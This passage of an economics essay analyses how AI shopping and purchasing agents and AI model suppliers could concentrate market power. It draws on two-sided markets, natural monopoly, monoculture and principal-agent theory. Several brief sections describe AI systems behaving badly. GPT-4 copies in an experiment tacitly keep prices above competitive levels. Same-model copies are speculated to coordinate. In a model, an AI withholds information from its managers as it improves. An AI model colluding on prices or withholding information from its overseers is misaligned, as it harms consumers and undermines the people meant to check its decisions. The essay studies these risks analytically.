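AI agents could also gain power over sellers without any one of them dominating the market. Mark Armstrong described how platforms can do this in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006), and called it a competitive bottleneck. When each person uses only one platform, platforms compete hard for users. But each platform is then the only way to reach its own users, so sellers who want to reach everyone have to deal with every platform on the terms it sets.

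For example, suppose two shopping agents have 500 users each, and each user shops only through their own agent. A shop makes $20 a year from each user it reaches. Either agent can charge the shop up to $10,000 a year for access, because a shop that refuses loses all 500 of that agent's users. The other agent can't take this business by charging less, because it has different users and the shop already deals with it.

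Serving a user costs the agent $12 a year, which leaves $8 of the fee. Competition for users pushes the agents to give that away too, for instance as cashback. In the end the agents make no unusual profit, the users get a free service and $8 a year, and the shop keeps nothing. (If shops raise their prices to cover the fee, users lose part of what they gained.)

The number of agents doesn't change this result. Fifty agents with 20 users each could still charge suppliers $20 per user. A competitive bottleneck would therefore support premise 2, that the role confers power over suppliers, even if premise 3 were false. It would also be hard to recognise from prices and profits, because users pay nothing and agents only cover their costs.

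An agent can charge a shop less if the shop can reach the same people in other ways. If a fifth of the agent's users also ask the other agent before they buy, a shop that refuses to pay loses only 400 users, so the agent can charge at most $8,000. If half of those 400 would go to the shop's own website when the agent left it out, the limit falls to $4,000.

Both escapes require users to look beyond the agent's answer. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon et al., 2026) points out that a shopper who sends an agent gets back a short list and never sees the products it dropped. The French authority notes that assistants typically offer only a few options, though at least three, while a search engine's first page has ten links. Five equally good shops would have to compete for three places, which would further increase the agent's bargaining power.

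The evidence on multi-homing is mixed. According to Apptopia data reported by Fortune, one in five AI users used several apps, while the Autorité de la concurrence concluded that people and companies often use several agents. People who use several may also use each for a different job. A programmer who writes code with Claude and shops with ChatGPT still has only one shopping agent, so a shop can't bypass ChatGPT by dealing with Anthropic.

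For now, most shops can reach customers without an agent. Agents sent French shops less than 5 percent of their visitors in 2026, according to the opinion. In early 2024, about 48 percent had come directly and 39 percent through unpaid search results. Huang reports that AI sent the American chains Walmart and Target more than 1.5 percent of their visitors in early 2026. Some companies consulted by the French authority expected the French share to approach 25 percent by 2030, but they had an interest in the outcome. Many shoppers are also reluctant to delegate to agents. In a French survey cited in the opinion, the main obstacle, at 57 percent, was the wish to keep full control.

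Early attempts to charge sellers partly fit Armstrong's model. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for American users on its free and "Go" plans. The price per thousand views started at $60 and fell to $25 by April, which suggests that advertisers thought they could reach ChatGPT's users elsewhere. OpenAI says the ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic has said it will keep Claude free of ads, and the AI search company Perplexity dropped its own tests for fear of losing users' trust.

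An agent could use the same power for its users' benefit. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI recommends products selectively to push prices down. In the shopping example, the agent could demand discounts worth $20 per user and charge no fee, but the shop would be no better off.

### How agents could loosen lock-in

The opposing case is that AI agents would make it easier to switch suppliers. Suppose a driver could save $60 a year by changing insurer, but would rather lose $75 than spend an evening comparing policies and filling in forms. The driver stays, and the insurer can keep charging $60 too much. If an agent reduces the effort of switching to the equivalent of $5, the driver leaves, and insurers can no longer overcharge by much more than $5.

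Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents to make markets more efficient by lowering the costs of searching, communicating and agreeing contracts. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* gives examples of these tasks, such as switching mobile phone companies and negotiating a discount from an internet provider.

Easy searching would also prevent the tipping in the example. If every buyer multi-homed through an agent that searched both marketplaces, a seller listed only on B would reach all 1,000 buyers, and A's larger audience would no longer be an advantage. This is a strong reason to doubt that today's marketplaces will keep their hold on shoppers, but a weaker reason to doubt concentration in general, since the buyers might all use the same agent to search.

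Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to create new frictions, including congestion. A plumber who used to get five enquiries for every job might get fifty when agents can ask everyone in town for a quote. Since most would come to nothing, the plumber might answer only enquiries from a platform that checks whether customers are serious. That platform would have a coordination role that nobody needed before.

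Another new friction is price obfuscation, which makes it hard to tell what something costs. Manchon and co-authors describe a test in which 437 volunteers tried to buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one Washington supermarket, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said its price tests were random and used no personal data, and it soon ended them. If many sellers priced this way, an agent would need data on other people's offers to assess its user's, which would favour agents with many users.

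Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall.

### What makes an agent hard to leave

An AI agent that helps its user switch insurers may be harder to leave than the insurer was. It stores past conversations, preferences and working instructions, which a new agent would have to learn from scratch. If the user values the effort of teaching a new agent at $40, the old one can steer them into purchases that leave them nearly $40 worse off before switching becomes worthwhile.

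Developers have started to let users move an agent's memory to a competing agent. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that gives users a text to paste into their old agent, which replies with the information it has stored about them, and users then copy that reply into Claude. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini in France in May. The Autorité de la concurrence points out that the old agent's developer could block such requests. The tools also do little for people who want to keep using two agents, since each agent's memory would soon be out of date.

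Permissions are a larger obstacle for companies. An agent that places orders needs access to email, files and accounts, and the company has to decide what the agent may read and do in each. One respondent told the authority that safe ways to delegate these permissions are far from settled. A company that changes agents may also have to retrain staff, rebuild connections to its software and wait for a multi-year contract to expire. Microsoft's Copilot has an advantage in companies that use Word and Outlook, because developers of outside agents often can't get equally deep access.

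Users may adopt the default AI agent without thinking about the choice. Google can install Gemini on Android phones, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners use, and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp. But OpenAI and Anthropic became large without their own phone system or messaging service, and a place on a popular device doesn't guarantee users. OpenAI was reportedly disappointed by how few it gained when Apple built ChatGPT into its voice assistant, Siri.

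The French authority's six recommendations deal with many of these obstacles:

1. Governments should fully enforce existing law, try guidelines before new legislation, and make any new rules at European level.
2. Competition authorities should watch large technology companies' stakes in and partnerships with rival agent developers, whether users can really replace a default agent, and what determines an agent's rankings.
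3. Regulators should protect fair access to the channels through which developers distribute agents, especially the cloud companies' marketplaces for AI models.
4. Public bodies should help users compare agents, test the agents themselves and coordinate their work.
5. Companies should let outside agents connect to their services, and let users move to another agent without losing much information.
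6. The industry should develop standards for agent shopping openly, so that no dominant company controls them.

These recommendations are advisory, and the authority says in its English summary, *AI agents*, that they do not prejudge any future enforcement. Portable memory would directly reduce the $40 in the example. The recommendations offer less help to a shop that an agent leaves out. One retailer asked for an explanation of how agents rank offers and perhaps a way to contest the result, but the authority recommends only vigilance about rankings.

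Open standards make it easier for shops to list their products with many AI agents. Without them, a shop has to build a separate connection for every agent, so it may connect only to the biggest. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published an open-source format for agent purchases in September 2025, and Google followed in January 2026 with another, developed with companies including Shopify, Walmart and Visa. Supporting two formats takes much less work than supporting a dozen, but shops must apply to join OpenAI's programme and regularly send it their catalogues, so OpenAI can still decide which shops take part.

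### How agents have behaved in test markets

Easy search protects sellers only if agents compare what they find. Microsoft researchers tested whether they do in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which some AI agents represent customers and others represent businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and then buy. Because the customers and businesses are invented, the researchers can calculate how much each customer gains from a purchase and compare it with the best possible result.

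The best models came close to that result when the search tool found them the right businesses, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Whoever controlled the order in which offers arrived in such a market would have a lot of power. These models are from 2025, though, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

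A bias shared by many agents does more damage than the mistakes of individual shoppers. If a thousand people each choose a slightly wrong coffee machine, their errors roughly cancel out and no maker gains much. Hadfield and Koh note that errors no longer cancel out when agents systematically favour certain marketplaces, and that prices then reflect what people want less accurately.

The French authority ran a more recent test with real products. It built its own AI agents and asked them 550 shopping questions, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. The results show how much the choice of sources depended on the agent and the subject:

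| Subject | Questions | Websites cited by OpenAI's agent | Websites cited by Google's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 100 | 42 | 112 |
| Hotels and accommodation | 50 | 152 | 276 |

OpenAI's agent drew on fewer than half as many websites for transport as Google's. In both subjects, a traveller who asked both agents would probably have seen a wider choice. The agents also relied heavily on a few sites. The discussion site Reddit was ChatGPT's most consulted source, at 87 percent for questions about discovering products. For questions closer to a purchase, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo in 87 percent of answers. Some of the power over what shoppers see may therefore lie with the sites that agents read. The test counted sources, not sales, so it can't show how much business a shop loses when an agent ignores it.

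### Whether shops can keep agents out

A shop with enough customers of its own could refuse to deal with outside agents. Amazon has tried this with Comet, a Perplexity web browser whose built-in assistant can place orders for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

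Amazon sued in November 2025 under a federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant from the store. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. It reasoned that when a user gives the assistant a task, it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). In September the court declined to rehear the matter. The underlying case was still under way in early November, Manchon and co-authors report.

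The ruling makes it harder for a shop to use hacking law against an agent that acts on a customer's instructions. But it concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win, and it doesn't require Amazon to make its store easy for agents to use. Amazon also limits the programs that AI companies use to read websites. Huang gives this as one reason Amazon gets a smaller share of its visitors from AI than Walmart and Target do.

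Amazon has more to lose from outside agents than most shops. It sells advertising in its search results, which an agent's user never sees, and it has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. According to Sensor Tower, customers who used Rufus bought something at nearly twice the rate of those who didn't, although people who ask about a product may already be closer to buying it. Katz and Shapiro's model would predict Amazon's resistance to outside agents, since the company with the largest network has the least to gain from compatibility, while a small shop that shut agents out would mostly lose customers.

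Owners of large platforms can also block rival agents from reaching their users. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for competing AI assistants while it investigates. WhatsApp has about 3 billion users, and the Commission called it an essential entry point for assistants to reach European consumers.

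## Whether AI models are a natural monopoly, and what follows when rivals use the same one

Opening WhatsApp to competing assistants helps only if competing assistants exist. If one company could supply AI models more cheaply than several could, users, shops and carmakers might all come to depend on it, even if the platforms were open. A single model could also spread through an industry without a monopoly, because ten competing carmakers could all use copies of it to do their purchasing.

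### Why one supplier can be cheaper than two

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than any two or more firms. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q. Economists call costs subadditive if

$$C(Q_1 + Q_2) < C(Q_1) + C(Q_2)$$

for every way of dividing the work between two firms.

AI models seem to fit this description because they cost a lot to train and little to use. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on training, and each task the model performs costs 1 cent. If customers want 500 billion tasks a year, one developer can do them all for $6 billion, or 1.2 cents each. Two developers that each train a model and do half the tasks spend $7 billion in total, or 1.4 cents per task. If their models are identical, each developer undercuts the other until the price reaches 1 cent, and neither recovers what it spent on training. Eventually one leaves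 the market, and the other can raise its price.

One developer is always cheaper than two in this example, but the difference shrinks as the market grows. If F is the cost of training and V is the total cost of use, a second developer raises the industry's costs by the fraction F/(F + V). The increase is 67 percent when use costs $0.5 billion a year, 17 percent at $5 billion and 2 percent at $50 billion. Customers who value variety might be willing to pay 2 percent more for it.

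### The case for natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. They cited the cost of training and shortages of talent, data and computing power. They also noted that one developer can make models for several uses more cheaply than separate developers can. But they expected intense competition among less capable models.

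The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have made a similar case, and want governments to intervene early. Their argument also has a second part, about data, as summarised by their critics Goldstein and Salib (2026) in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. The first company in a market learns from its customers, improves its product and so attracts more customers to learn from.

The market soon became more crowded. According to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but a year later 14 companies had models that surpassed the original version. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

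Korinek and Vipra still saw pressure towards natural monopoly, because spending on computing power for the leading models had been roughly tripling every year. Suppose customers pay $12 billion a year more than the models cost to run, and the developers share this equally. If training costs each developer $1 billion a year, the market can support twelve developers. If training costs triple every year and the $12 billion stays the same, it can support four developers the next year and only one the year after. If the $12 billion also triples every year, all twelve can stay. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear whether training costs or the money available to cover them would grow faster. *Concentrating intelligence*, the version published in 2025, still describes concentration as a possible future tendency.

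They also describe a feedback loop that could outweigh all of this. A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner, so its lead may grow with each generation unless further progress becomes harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, and its developer gets far ahead of every rival.

### The case against

Goldstein and Salib reply that imitation is cheap. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better model for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work without those costs.

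They give two reasons to expect this to continue. First, better methods halve the cost of training a model of given ability about every eight months, so a $1 billion model would cost about $350 million to match after one year and $125 million after two. They suggest that railways would have been a less troublesome monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast. Second, performance rises slowly with computing power, so a developer with a much smaller budget can get fairly close to the leader.

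They also doubt that customers' data give the leader a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires good problems and reliable ways to check the answers, both of which engineers can create without customers. But user data may become more important again. The newsletter Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback. This could plausibly happen in purchasing, where a developer with many carmakers as customers could learn which suppliers proved reliable.

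Finally, Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power may be useful. They read the work of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt as showing that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from their improvements. A frontier developer that earns high profits for six months before imitators arrive may be close to that balance.

Goldstein and Salib's case is weakest on the size of the fixed cost. They compare a training run of about $1 billion with perhaps $5 billion for running the model and more than $10 billion in revenue. On those figures, a second developer adds only 17 percent to the industry's costs. But a developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for research and failed experiments, and they themselves attribute the leading companies' losses mainly to research, development and growth. If this spending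 raised the fixed cost to $5 billion, a second developer would add 50 percent.

Both sides expect strong competition behind the frontier, so the leader's pricing power depends largely on whether a six-month-old model is good enough. It probably is for checking invoices. But when a carmaker's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, the company with the better model may gain on every contract, even if the other company's model would have been the best in the world six months earlier. Followers would therefore limit what the leader can charge for routine work more than what it can charge for an advantage over a rival.

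Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out vertical integration, in which one company works at several stages of production, such as chips, models and shopping services, so their argument can't show who would coordinate other industries. A company could face a dozen competitors in AI models and still direct most of a country's orders through a marketplace it owned.

They also distinguish market power from other kinds of power. In one of their scenarios, the world economy reaches $672 trillion in 2045 and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 percent, so their shareholders earn little for businesses of that size. But the four companies would perform about 6 percent of the world's economic activity, and how they did it would greatly affect all their suppliers.

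### What the market for models looks like now

The speed of imitation is easiest to see in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

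Some tests show a longer delay. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a delay of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public scores may therefore overstate how good open models are. A carmaker's purchasing decisions are more like a private test, so the shortest estimates probably understate the delay for this kind of work. Measuring the delay in months can also be misleading, because if the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe sped up progress, a follower could stay four months behind while the difference in ability kept growing.

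Prices fit Goldstein and Salib's account better than the monopoly account. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75 percent accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. A company's total bill may still rise, because agents process far more text per task than chatbots do.

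Market shares depend heavily on whose use one counts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an HHI of about 1,150 from July 2026 usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many different models. That is far below the 3,030 for the three leading consumer assistants. The largest supplier on OpenRouter had a 19 percent share. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most. A carmaker that had connected a model to its contracts and supplier records would switch less.

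### Chips and cloud computing

The companies that supply the AI developers face much less competition. Akimitsu measured each layer with the same index:

| Layer | Share of the largest supplier or suppliers | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19% (largest) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57% (largest) | 4,174 |
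| AI chips | 86% (largest) | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chip and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

(Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips, but the largest firm's share alone contributes 86², or 7,396.)

These suppliers could limit the imitation on which Goldstein and Salib's case depends, because a follower also needs chips. Akimitsu explains that a supplier can use this power by raising its price or by refusing to sell. A price increase raises the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is such a small share of a chip's cost that even doubling its price would barely raise that cost, but a factory that can't get any has to stop. AI chips are a large part of what a developer spends, so their supplier can use both methods.

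The leading chip and cloud companies can influence which AI companies get to make decisions such as who supplies a car's seats, even though they don't make those decisions themselves. They could, for instance, give one developer early access to new chips. The OECD warns that such partnerships could create lasting advantages for a handful of companies. Goldstein and Salib point out that integration can also add competition. For example, Google designs its own AI chips, which makes it a challenger to Nvidia, the dominant chip designer.

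### What dear or cheap AI would do to other industries

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. Suppose, for example, that making a chair takes $40 of skilled labour and $60 of unskilled labour, and that AI can replace the unskilled labour. If competing AI suppliers charge $5 per chair, the cost of a chair falls from $100 to $45 and customers benefit. A monopolist can charge almost $60. The chair then costs nearly as much as before, the unskilled workers have still lost their jobs, and the money that used to pay them leaves the country.

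An AI monopolist can't charge more than its customers save by switching from the old method. Athey and Scott Morton find that it typically charges that maximum. As displaced workers look for other jobs, their wages fall, which makes the old method cheaper. If unskilled wages fall by 10 percent, a chair made the old way costs $94, and the monopolist has to reduce its fee to $54.

They describe a possible "double harm" to displaced workers, who lose income when AI arrives and then pay more for goods if the price of AI rises. The higher price doesn't bring their jobs back as long as AI remains cheaper than human labor.

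The monopolist can also charge each firm a fixed fee for access, which in the model reduces the number of firms that a given amount of customer spending can support. If each chair maker has fixed costs of $1 million, an access fee of $500,000 cuts the number of chair makers by a third. Customers have less choice, and the industry is more concentrated even though no chair maker has become better at its job. If a government caps only one of the two fees, the monopolist raises the other.

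These results depend on the assumptions that AI has one supplier and that its profits leave the country. The first assumption doesn't fit today's market, where prices are falling. The second fits a country that imports all its AI, and possibly also one where the profits go to a few wealthy shareholders.

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, assumes nearly the opposite, that new AI producers can enter freely. In its model, adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms do it first. When AI improves, these firms expand and concentration rises. But as AI gets cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and win back some of the business. Concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. About 18 percent of American businesses used AI around the end of 2025, which implies that further adoption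 should reduce concentration.

The data fit this pattern loosely. Between 2010 and 2018, American industries in which job advertisements shifted more towards AI skills also became more concentrated, but between 2019 and 2025 that link almost disappeared. In both periods, however, industries that adopted more AI had larger increases in the margin of price over cost. In the model, margins rise when AI becomes cheaper, because the firms that use it keep part of the saving. Firooz and colleagues stress that the data show correlations, not causes.

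Their forecast is about concentration among firms. If a hundred small chair makers survive because they can all rent the same AI model, the chair industry's HHI falls, even though that model now makes the decisions at all of them.

### When rivals use the same model

Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region whose farmers all plant the same crop. Suppose ten carmakers each buy 10 percent of the country's seats. Counted by firm, the HHI for seat purchases is 1,000, which looks competitive. Now suppose six of them let one AI model choose their suppliers and four use another. Counted by model, the HHI is

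$$60^2 + 40^2 = 5{,}200.$$

If all ten carmakers use the same model, the index for models is 10,000. The index for firms stays at 1,000 because no carmaker has gained or lost any business.

Monoculture matters to a supplier because it removes second opinions. Suppose each purchasing department wrongly rejects a good seat maker 10 percent of the time. If three departments make their mistakes independently, only one good seat maker in a thousand is rejected by all three. If all three use the same model and get the same answer, they act as a single buyer, and one in ten is rejected by all three. Good seat makers are accepted by 90 percent of buyers on average in both cases, so the average doesn't reveal the problem. But a firm can survive losing one customer, not all of them.

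The buyers can lose as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms choosing among the same job applicants can make worse hires overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. Every firm has a reason to adopt it anyway. When firms judge separately, one may spot a good candidate whom another overlooked, and a shared ranking removes that chance.

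Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of several hundred models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The graders that preferred AI-written product descriptions, whichever model had written them, showed the same tendency. An HHI calculated by model would therefore still overstate how many independent opinions a supplier can get.

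Vipra and Korinek also list the danger that a fault in one widely used model could affect much of the economy at once. If one carmaker's system mistakenly cuts off its door-latch supplier, the carmaker's customers can buy from competitors, but no one can build cars if every carmaker uses the same model and their systems all make that mistake in the same week.

### Language models that set prices

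Shared mistakes hurt suppliers without necessarily helping any buyer, but firms that price alike can profit from it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would learn to avoid price competition. They had two copies of GPT-4 run competing firms in a simulated market. In each round, each copy received past prices and sales, along with its own earlier notes, and set a new price. The researchers told each copy to earn as much profit as possible in the long run. They didn't mention collusion or let the copies send each other messages.

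Prices settled well above the competitive level, and the models' notes often included concerns about starting a price war. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, though they were still above the competitive level. An owner could therefore unknowingly cause higher prices with an innocent-looking instruction.

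GPT-4 is now old, and real markets have more sellers and less predictable customers than the experiments did. Programs also don't need to share a model to behave this way. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found that much simpler programs, which began with no knowledge of the market, learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. These experiments are good evidence that pricing systems can avoid competition without an agreement, but weaker evidence that identical copies are especially likely to do so.

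### RealPage and the pooling of data

The best-known real case involves software much simpler than a language model. RealPage, a company in Texas, sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data on their rents and vacancies, which it used to recommend rents to all of them. According to the complaint, it had about 80 percent of the market for such software. An HHI for apartments would not have revealed this, because the index can be low even when a city's landlords all use the same rent program.

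RealPage argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations. In November 2025 it agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department, so the government's claims against it did not go to trial. The settlement includes no fine or admission of wrongdoing. It bars the program from using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents, and any confidential data used to train the program must be at least a year old. RealPage also has to redesign features that aligned competitors' prices and accept a court-appointed monitor. In a separate case brought by renters, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay a total of over $141 million.

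A case about Las Vegas hotels shows how much pooling data matters. The hotels all licensed pricing software from one company, Cendyn, but the software did not pool their confidential data. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by hotel guests, because buying the same software did not by itself restrain competition between the hotels.

### One coordinator or many similar ones

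Buyers that act together can pay much less than buyers that merely act alike. The single carmaker that bought seats from many small workshops paid them $200 a seat, though one more was worth about $300 to it. If ten equal carmakers that value seats just as highly choose independently how many to buy, each has only a tenth of the single buyer's influence on the price, and they pay about $286. If one system decides for all ten to maximise their combined profit, the price falls back to $200, even though the HHI counted by firm is 1,000 in both cases.

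Using the same model doesn't by itself produce the $200 price. If each copy has only its own carmaker's data and seeks only that carmaker's profit, it can raise that profit by offering a little more than $200 and taking seats from the others. The ten copies might all overlook the same good workshop, but they would still bid against each other for the other workshops. Their decisions would be correlated without any one party controlling them.

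They become one coordinator if someone can steer them together. If the Justice Department's account was right, RealPage could have steered landlords this way, because it had their data and used it in one program for all of them. A model's developer could steer the carmakers even without their data. If an update made the model give more weight to the risk of late deliveries, all ten carmakers could move their orders from small workshops to large ones within days. The developer might not intend this, but after seeing it happen, it would know it could do it again.

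The copies could conceivably also coordinate on their own, without any messages between the companies. A copy that knows its competitors use the same model might reason that they will offer whatever it offers, and that ten offers of $200 are better for its carmaker than ten offers of $286. Dai expected copies of one AI to work well together inside a company because they would share its goals. Here the copies would have different goals and would coordinate because they reason alike. This possibility is more speculative than a developer's power over its own model.

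An experiment could help tell these cases apart. The tester would first give one carmaker's copy a good private reason to pay more, such as an urgent order, and see whether it outbids the others. The tester would then change only that copy's instructions and see whether the other nine change their offers before they could have learned of the change from the market. A carmaker can run the first half on its own system. It can't see inside its competitors' systems, so the second half would need the developer's cooperation or a regulator with access to all ten.

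## Who holds the power: the AI system, its operator or its owner

When an AI system picks a seat supplier for a carmaker, the system, its developer or the carmaker could plausibly hold the power. The system makes the choice. The developer trained the system, can change it with an update and can cut off access. The carmaker wrote the system's instructions, signs the contract and can switch to another product. The argument's fourth premise, that control will rest with the AI or its owner and not with many people, does not clearly specify which of the three will have control.

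The carmaker also consists of more than one party. Its shareholders own the company and its managers run it, and those two roles had separated long before anyone could delegate a decision to software.

### Owners who do not control

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means documented this split in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They examined who could in practice choose the board at the 200 largest American companies outside finance. In 44 percent of the companies, which held 58 percent of the group's wealth, no shareholder owned enough to choose the board, so the managers in effect picked the directors who were supposed to supervise them. A shareholder with a hundredth of a percent of a railway could vote but had little reason to study its accounts.

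Berle and Means concluded that income from property had become separate from control over its use. AI could divide ownership again, with shareholders receiving the dividends, managers keeping the right to sign and an AI system making the decisions. Rising profits at companies with AI coordinators would therefore be weak evidence that the owners have kept control, since many of the companies Berle and Means studied paid dividends to shareholders who made no decisions.

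### How often the better-informed party decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the split between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but won't if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing.

In the model, the two of them choose among several projects that look alike until someone studies them. At least one project is so bad that guessing isn't worthwhile. The boss learns which project is best with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks the project the boss prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss approves whatever the subordinate proposes. The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability

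$$(1-E)\,e.$$

The figures below are invented, but they show how much can change while the carmaker keeps every formal right.

| | With a human buyer | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the carmaker's managers are informed (E) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the buyer or system is informed (e) | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Managers decide | 60% | 10% |
| Buyer or system decides | 28% | about 86% |
| Nobody knows enough, so no contract | 12% | about 4% |

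Why would managers let E fall so far? Let B be what the best supplier is worth to the carmaker, and α the fraction of B that it gets, on average, from the supplier its subordinate prefers. Before the cost of checking, the carmaker can expect

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B,$$

so raising E by one percentage point is worth (1 − αe)B/100. With B at $100,000 and α at 0.8, that comes to $440 when e is 0.7 and only $240 when e is 0.95. A better-informed subordinate nearly halves the value of checking, and sensible managers check less.

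The carmaker expects $82,400 per contract in the table's first case and $78,400 in the second, so checking less is profitable if it saves more than $4,000 per contract. Owners can therefore knowingly give up most of their real authority and make money by doing so. But if α is really 0.5, the second case yields only $52,750, and managers who study one contract in ten have little evidence for estimating α.

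Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overloaded bosses, urgent decisions and several bosses who must all agree before they can intervene. Purchasing software could easily create the first two conditions by producing more contracts than anyone can read and settling them within minutes. Reversing a decision can also be expensive. If moving an order back to the old seat maker costs $50,000, the carmaker won't reverse a switch that loses it less than that.

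The model is also somewhat reassuring for owners. Close supervision of human staff has a drawback, because buyers whose bosses keep overruling them stop looking for good suppliers. Software doesn't have to search less when it is overruled, so a carmaker can check its choices as often as the budget allows. Formal authority also helps managers who can't identify the best supplier. They can refuse to sign until the system documents that its chosen supplier is at least solvent, provided they can verify the documents.

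Whether the system would help them check depends on its aims. In the model, β is the fraction of its best possible outcome that a subordinate gets when the boss chooses. The subordinate gains from sharing information that makes checking easier for the boss only if β is greater than e. With β at 0.8, it shares the information when e is 0.7 and withholds it when e is 0.95. An AI whose aims exactly match the carmaker's has a β of 1 and always shares. One with slightly different aims could share information while it is mediocre and start withholding it as it improves, even if its aims stay the same.

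### Whether an AI system can bargain

The lone coordinator in the Shapley example received 22.5 of the 30 because nobody could produce anything without it. That share depends on the coordinator being able to refuse to take part. An AI system that follows instructions doesn't refuse, and if one copy fails, the carmaker can start another. Under standard bargaining theory, such a system would get nothing, and the value it adds would go to whoever can instruct or replace it.

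The developer and the carmaker divide that value between them, and the AI system receives none of it. The split depends on the carmaker's alternatives. Suppose a purchasing system saves the carmaker $10 million a year, while a rival system that costs the same to run would save $9 million and is sold at cost. The first developer can then charge up to $1 million above cost. If switching systems would cost the carmaker another $2 million that year, the first developer can charge up to $3 million above cost. If the carmaker had no rival system or other way to get the savings, the developer could take nearly all of the $10 million.

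An AI system could make most of the decisions even if it collects none of the income. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss chooses among competing subordinates and pays the least they would accept, a fixed wage that the model sets at zero. The subordinate has no leverage over pay but still has real authority 28 or 86 percent of the time. So the withholding argument is a strong reason to expect that AI systems won't collect the income from coordination, but it doesn't show who will choose the suppliers.

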